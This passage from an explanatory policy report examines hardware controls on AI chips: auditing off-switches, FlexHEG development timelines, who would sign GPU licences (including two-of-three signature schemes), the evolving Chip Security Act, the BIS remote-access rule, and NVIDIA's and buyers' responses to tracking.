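If a government didn't trust the manufacturer of a chip with embedded off-switches, its auditors would first have to trace the routes through the chip to check that every calculation passed through several security blocks. They would then compare images of a random sample of dismantled chips with the approved layout. A change in the master pattern the factory uses to print the circuits would appear in every chip, so even a small sample could reveal it if the images were sharp enough. O'Gara and colleagues warn that smaller circuits and more layers make hidden changes harder to find.

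NVIDIA would have to show the auditors much of the GPU's layout, which is among its most valuable secrets. FlexHEG has an advantage here because it treats the GPU as a closed box. The auditors could concentrate on the guarantee processor and the enclosure, and would only need to know that the GPU had no other connection to the outside.

### How long would it take?

The published estimates are rough, partly because NVIDIA does not disclose its design schedules.

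| Proposal | Development | Time for new chips to displace old ones | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip governance (CNAS) | 1.5 to 4 years | A further 4 years | Assumes that leading chip firms do the work |
| FlexHEG built into new chips | 1 to 4 years | 2.7 to 3.9 years | Rough guess for development; Epoch AI's data on NVIDIA chips for displacement |
| FlexHEG added to existing servers | 2 to 4 years, if integration is easy | Not needed | Judgement in the FlexHEG proposal |
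| Tamper-evident enclosure alone | 1 to 3 years | Not needed | Adapting existing seals, locks and cameras |

If NVIDIA began work on a built-in FlexHEG in January 2027, these figures would put the changeover between late 2030 and the end of 2034. The proposal's original target was large-scale deployment by 2027, which now looks unachievable for anything that needs a new chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* gives no schedule, but says that hardware would take years to design and manufacture, and that replacing what is already in use would take longer.

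The displacement figures depend on how fast the industry grows. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated that the total computing power of NVIDIA chips was doubling every ten months. At that rate, the total would be about nine times as large after 2.7 years and 26 times as large after 3.9 years. If every new chip had the control, the old ones would provide about 11% and 4% of the total, respectively. If the total doubled only every 20 months, reaching those shares would take twice as long.

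Most of the old chips would still work, however. They would be too few for the largest training runs of the 2030s, but together they could do nearly everything they can do today. New hardware would therefore not help a regulator who is already worried about what current clusters can do.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* estimates that an outside group could develop a working system for $10 million to $100 million. Its estimates for the individual parts add up to at least 52 to 92 person-years: 2 to 10 for the enclosure, 12 to 44 for the guarantee processor, about 24 for recording and checking calculations, and 14 or more for deciding whether a workload follows the rules. Combining the parts and installing them in data centres would take more work.

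The development estimates may be too pessimistic, because AI could speed up chip design. In *From Prompts to Silicon* (2026), students used a language model to write and revise chip designs, while conventional tools checked the results. Two of the student designs were among eleven that passed all the physical checks required before manufacture. *CHIA* (2026) cites work from the same year in which an AI agent took 80 hours to build an accelerator for running AI models. These chips are far simpler than a data-centre GPU, but a security block or a guarantee processor would be too. Even with faster design, it would still take time to manufacture the chips, test them against attacks in a laboratory and replace the old ones.

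Ansari argues that the delay could defeat the plan. Building controls into chips is practical while a few companies make nearly all the advanced ones, but that may last only about as long as it would take to develop and spread the new hardware.

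## Who would hold control, and what do laws and companies say?

A GPU with a dependable licence check would need an authoriser to sign its licences. The authoriser could be the manufacturer, one government, an independent third party, or several parties acting together.

### Choosing an authoriser

NVIDIA would be the easiest choice to hold control. It already holds the firmware-signing key, so it could add or remove a licence check without anyone else's agreement. But it could abuse the role commercially, for instance by refusing licences for old GPUs so that customers have to buy new ones. The US government could also order it to refuse licences for political reasons. If NVIDIA lost its licence key, or a thief copied it, NVIDIA could sign the replacement firmware itself, though GPU owners with forged licences might refuse to install it.

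A government that controlled the licences would answer to its own courts and voters but not to foreign buyers, and it could use the licences as leverage in a trade dispute unrelated to AI. Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying the American F-35 fighter jet, partly over concerns about US control through its software, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. If a government lost its licence key, NVIDIA would have to sign the replacement firmware, and in the meantime chips would stop working as their allowances ran out.

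An independent third party could be an international agency or a certified company like the one CSET recommends for location checks. It would have no chips to sell and perhaps no foreign policy to pursue. But the government of the country where it was based could put pressure on it, or a smuggler could bribe an employee. Keeping backup copies of its key in several countries would protect against loss but give thieves more places to steal it from. If the key were lost or stolen, the third party would need new firmware from NVIDIA, just as a government would.

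A foreign buyer could check only part of any such arrangement. If the firmware were open, the buyer could confirm which public keys it accepts. NVIDIA's firmware is mostly closed, so today the buyer would have to trust the company's list of keys. Even an open list wouldn't show who has copies of the private keys or what orders those people follow. An international agency could let the buyer's auditors observe its work, which a national security agency probably wouldn't.

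### Two signatures out of three

Suppose a data centre in Malaysia has GPUs that need a new licence every week. Each GPU stores three public keys, one each for the US Commerce Department, the Malaysian government and an international agency. It accepts a licence signed by any two of these bodies.

If Commerce refuses to sign because of a trade dispute, Malaysia and the agency can still provide the two valid signatures the GPU needs, and the data centre keeps running. If the agency later finds that the owner has broken the rules, and both it and Commerce refuse to sign, Malaysia can't supply both signatures itself because the GPU counts each key only once.

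The arrangement also makes theft and loss less dangerous. If each key independently has a probability *p* of being stolen in a given year, the chance that a thief gets at least two is

3*p*<sup>2</sup>(1 − *p*) + *p*<sup>3</sup>.

With an invented figure of 2% for *p*, and the same figure for the chance that a party loses its key, the possible rules compare as follows:

| Signatures needed | Chance that a thief can issue licences | Chance that nobody can issue them |
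|---|---|---|
| The only key | 2% | 2% |
| Any one of three | 5.9% | 0.0008% |
| Any two of three | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| All three | 0.0008% | 5.9% |

Requiring all three signatures gives the best protection against theft and a party that wants to license chips improperly. But it also lets any one party stop every chip, either on purpose or by losing its key. Requiring two of three is a reasonable compromise if the parties are independent. If NVIDIA took the agency's place, a US order could make NVIDIA refuse whenever Commerce did, and Malaysia could not approve a licence alone. NVIDIA could also bypass the vote if it could still replace the licence firmware using only its own signature.

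The three parties could instead split a single private key. In a toy example, the secret is 7 and the line is *y* = 7 + 3*x*. The parties receive the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line and find where it crosses *x* = 0, which gives 7. One party alone cannot find the secret, because infinitely many lines pass through a single point. Real schemes use remainders after division by a large prime, and each party computes its part of the signature without revealing its share. The parties should generate the shares jointly, because anyone who created the whole key first could keep a copy.

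A split key would suit a small security block, which would have to check only one ordinary signature. But the buyer couldn't tell from that signature who had taken part. A suspicious buyer would probably prefer separate signatures, which show who approved each licence.

### The Chip Security Act

No US law requires a licence check in a GPU. The most advanced proposal in Congress, the Chip Security Act, is mainly about finding smuggled chips. Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced the original text on 8 May 2025 (US Congress' *Chip Security Act*, 2025). Four Republicans and four Democrats sponsored a House version a week later. A House committee approved a revised bill 42 to 0 (The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*).

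Representative Bill Huizenga, the lead House sponsor, then offered another revision as an addition to the annual defence bill. This text, US Congress' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dates from 28 June 2026 and differs considerably from the original:

| | May 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First requirement | Location verification on every covered chip before export | A reliable way to tell whether an exported chip has gone to a forbidden destination |
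| Deadline | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| Study of further mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years, then yearly for three years |
| After the study | Commerce must require the mechanisms it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them |

The June text lets Commerce choose among several methods for the first requirement. Commerce could accept regular inspections or inventories at the approved site, or a periodic statement from a reliable company, normally one headquartered in the United States, that all its chips are accounted for. (The bill calls this statement an "attestation", but a company makes it, not a GPU.) It could also accept ping-based location verification with a trusted landmark server, or any other method that gives "significant confidence". An exporter might therefore comply without using the GPU's security processor.

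The later study covers harder problems. Commerce would have to examine ways to prevent tampering and unauthorised use, including their effect on performance and any new weaknesses they create, and estimate the cost of defeating each method on a large scale. The 2025 text listed workload verification and ways to change how illicitly acquired chips function. The June text names neither, although its wording is broad enough to include both.

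Both parts would cover data-centre AI chips abroad, but not chips inside the United States. Commerce could waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on US competitiveness and other conditions were met, after giving Congress 30 days' notice. The text also states that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch, hardware changes for location checks, or a mechanism that stops a chip from working outside a permitted area.

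If the June version became law on 31 December 2026, Commerce would have to send Congress its first report in late July 2027 and issue a final rule by the end of that year. The study would be due by the end of 2028, and requirements based on it might not arrive until the end of 2030. Rehman (2026) considers this far too slow in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post on a slightly earlier version of the bill. Rehman also notes that "periodic" inspections need not be unannounced, so an owner could move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrive. The criticism is fair, but Commerce could fix this problem in the detailed rules.

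### The defence bill and the remote-access rule

The House passed its own version of the defence bill on 22 July 2026, and the chip measures became part of the negotiations over a final text. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the committee responsible for Cotton's bill, first backed the measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). A senior House Republican released the text of the bill on 8 December. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the bill includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, and that the House could vote that week. The requirements were close to becoming law but not yet in force, and their wording may differ from the June version.

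The Commerce Department has meanwhile acted on remote access, where a Chinese company rents GPUs abroad instead of smuggling them. On 15 November, BIS (2026) announced the interim rule that took effect four days later. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes whom the rule's two main licence requirements cover:

- Data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Macau counts too.
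- Buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Qualifying buyers with US headquarters are exempt, but the exporter has to report these sales.

An export licence gives a company legal permission to ship or use equipment. The GPU doesn't check the licence, and it will keep running if the Commerce Department withdraws it. The defence bill would require Commerce to control remote access by licence, so a later administration couldn't simply drop the policy.

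Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat and former physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters in 2025 that he planned a bill covering location tracking and a way to prevent unlicensed chips from starting up. The Chip Security Act, which he co-sponsors, includes the tracking but not the startup restriction. In 2027 he intends to propose compulsory licences for operating advanced GPUs, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026).

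### Is location tracking feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In July 2025 it had joined other industry groups in asking Congress for a full technical review before it passed any law, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

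Foster says NVIDIA told him something different. According to Newsroom America, he recalled in November 2026 that the company's representatives had responded to the idea with "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and NVIDIA didn't respond to requests to confirm his account. But his account is plausible, because The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reported in December 2025 that NVIDIA had already demonstrated such software privately, three months before the association's objection.

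The objection that chip tracking is untested is stronger than the objection that it is infeasible. Supporters reply that nobody can test tracking on a global scale without deploying it. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, calls this a Catch-22. The June text of the bill also reduces the risk, because Commerce could fall back on inspections if pings worked badly.

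Cost is probably a minor obstacle. CSIS estimates that the firmware update would cost under $1 million and the 100 to 500 landmark servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. It also reports that critics called the original six-month deadline unrealistic because major chip redesigns take two to three years. That objection is much weaker against the June version, which allows a year and doesn't require new hardware for location checks.

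### Backdoors and kill switches

In August 2025, NVIDIA published a statement with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A backdoor is a hidden way into a system, and a kill switch lets someone disable the system remotely. Transformer reports that NVIDIA saw tracking as part of the same problem, because distrust among foreign customers could reduce its sales.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law also makes a security argument against the Act, comparing it to the Clipper chip, a US encryption device from the 1990s that gave the government a way to read people's messages. Officials insisted that the chip was secure, but an AT&T researcher found a major flaw in 1994, and only one commercial phone ever used the chip.

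The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that a ping neither reads the GPU's data nor stops its work. This answers the objection to location checks well, though any new software that communicates with outside servers can contain bugs. The reply does not apply to licensing, because an authoriser would have the kind of power that NVIDIA rejects in its statement.

The group also overstates two of the bill's protections. It says the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the June text says only that the Act doesn't direct Commerce to require one and doesn't limit the department's other enforcement powers. The group says location data would stay with companies unless they found a problem, but the text allows Commerce to keep a record of every covered chip's location and current user, and to demand that information from companies.

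Other supporters care mainly about enforcement. FDD Action (2026), a foreign-policy advocacy group, endorsed the bill because it would make export controls more effective. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also called for the government to explore location verification.

NVIDIA's public position has shifted. *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that when NVIDIA made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for foreign neoclouds, it also backed efforts to write the remote-access rules into law. NVIDIA had earlier distinguished hardware backdoors from software features that users control. That distinction is harder to maintain once the company makes the software compulsory.

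Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, has changed his account of smuggling too. In May 2025 he said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." Caro (2026) quotes both statements in *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*. The committee questioned Huang about sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, and about his relationship with one of its former executives. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said he hadn't believed Megaspeed was diverting chips. He presented Fleet Intelligence as a tool against smuggling, but said no company could stop smuggling alone and promised to share information with the government.

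### China's questions about the H20

In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a less powerful GPU that the company designed for the Chinese market. CSIS says the regulator cited claims by US experts that the chips could reveal their location or let someone disable them remotely. The US government had reversed a restriction on H20 sales weeks earlier.

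NVIDIA denied that the chip had any backdoor, and its August slogan was part of the response. The timing was awkward because a senior US official said that same week that Washington was discussing possible software or physical changes to chips to track their location better, according to Bloomberg's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025).

The episode shows that discussing a control can damage trust before the control exists. Nobody has publicly shown that the H20 contained a backdoor, but while most of NVIDIA's firmware is closed, the company can't easily prove that it didn't. The episode is weak evidence about how other buyers would react, because China was already promoting its own chip makers and had reason to welcome doubts about an American product, whether or not it shared them.

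### Would buyers go elsewhere?

CSIS argues that tracking requirements could drive buyers to suppliers they see as more neutral, perhaps in Europe or Israel. It warns that China would present even a limited requirement as American overreach. If enough buyers left, the United States would lose sales and any influence the chips gave it.

For location checks, this argument seems fairly weak in the short term. The Act would also apply to AMD's exported accelerators, so buyers couldn't avoid it by switching from NVIDIA to AMD. Huawei is the obvious alternative, but Transformer described Chinese competitors in 2025 as far behind in quality and scale. Fleet Intelligence now gives buyers who object to it a reason to look for other suppliers, so NVIDIA's orders from foreign neoclouds should provide better evidence than anyone had in 2025.

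The argument is much stronger for an off-switch. A government that depends on imported GPUs for its hospitals or armed forces would have to consider what would happen if it fell out with the authoriser. It might accept slower chips to avoid that risk, much as some US allies are reconsidering the F-35. A vote in a two-of-three arrangement would help only if the government could verify that NVIDIA could not bypass it.

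Supporters reply that controls could also increase sales. If regulators can't tell where chips go, they may block exports to a whole region to stop a few smugglers. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that location checks would let regulators approve more sales to trusted buyers. This might apply to Malaysia. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips there, and proof that earlier shipments had stayed in place might help them get one.

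But under the June text of the Chip Security Act, Commerce would recommend where it could relax export controls for chips with security mechanisms, but wouldn't have to relax any. It would also still need information about each data centre's customers, which a location check can't provide. For sales to China itself, the reply is weak for now. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the defence bill would ban exports of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months.
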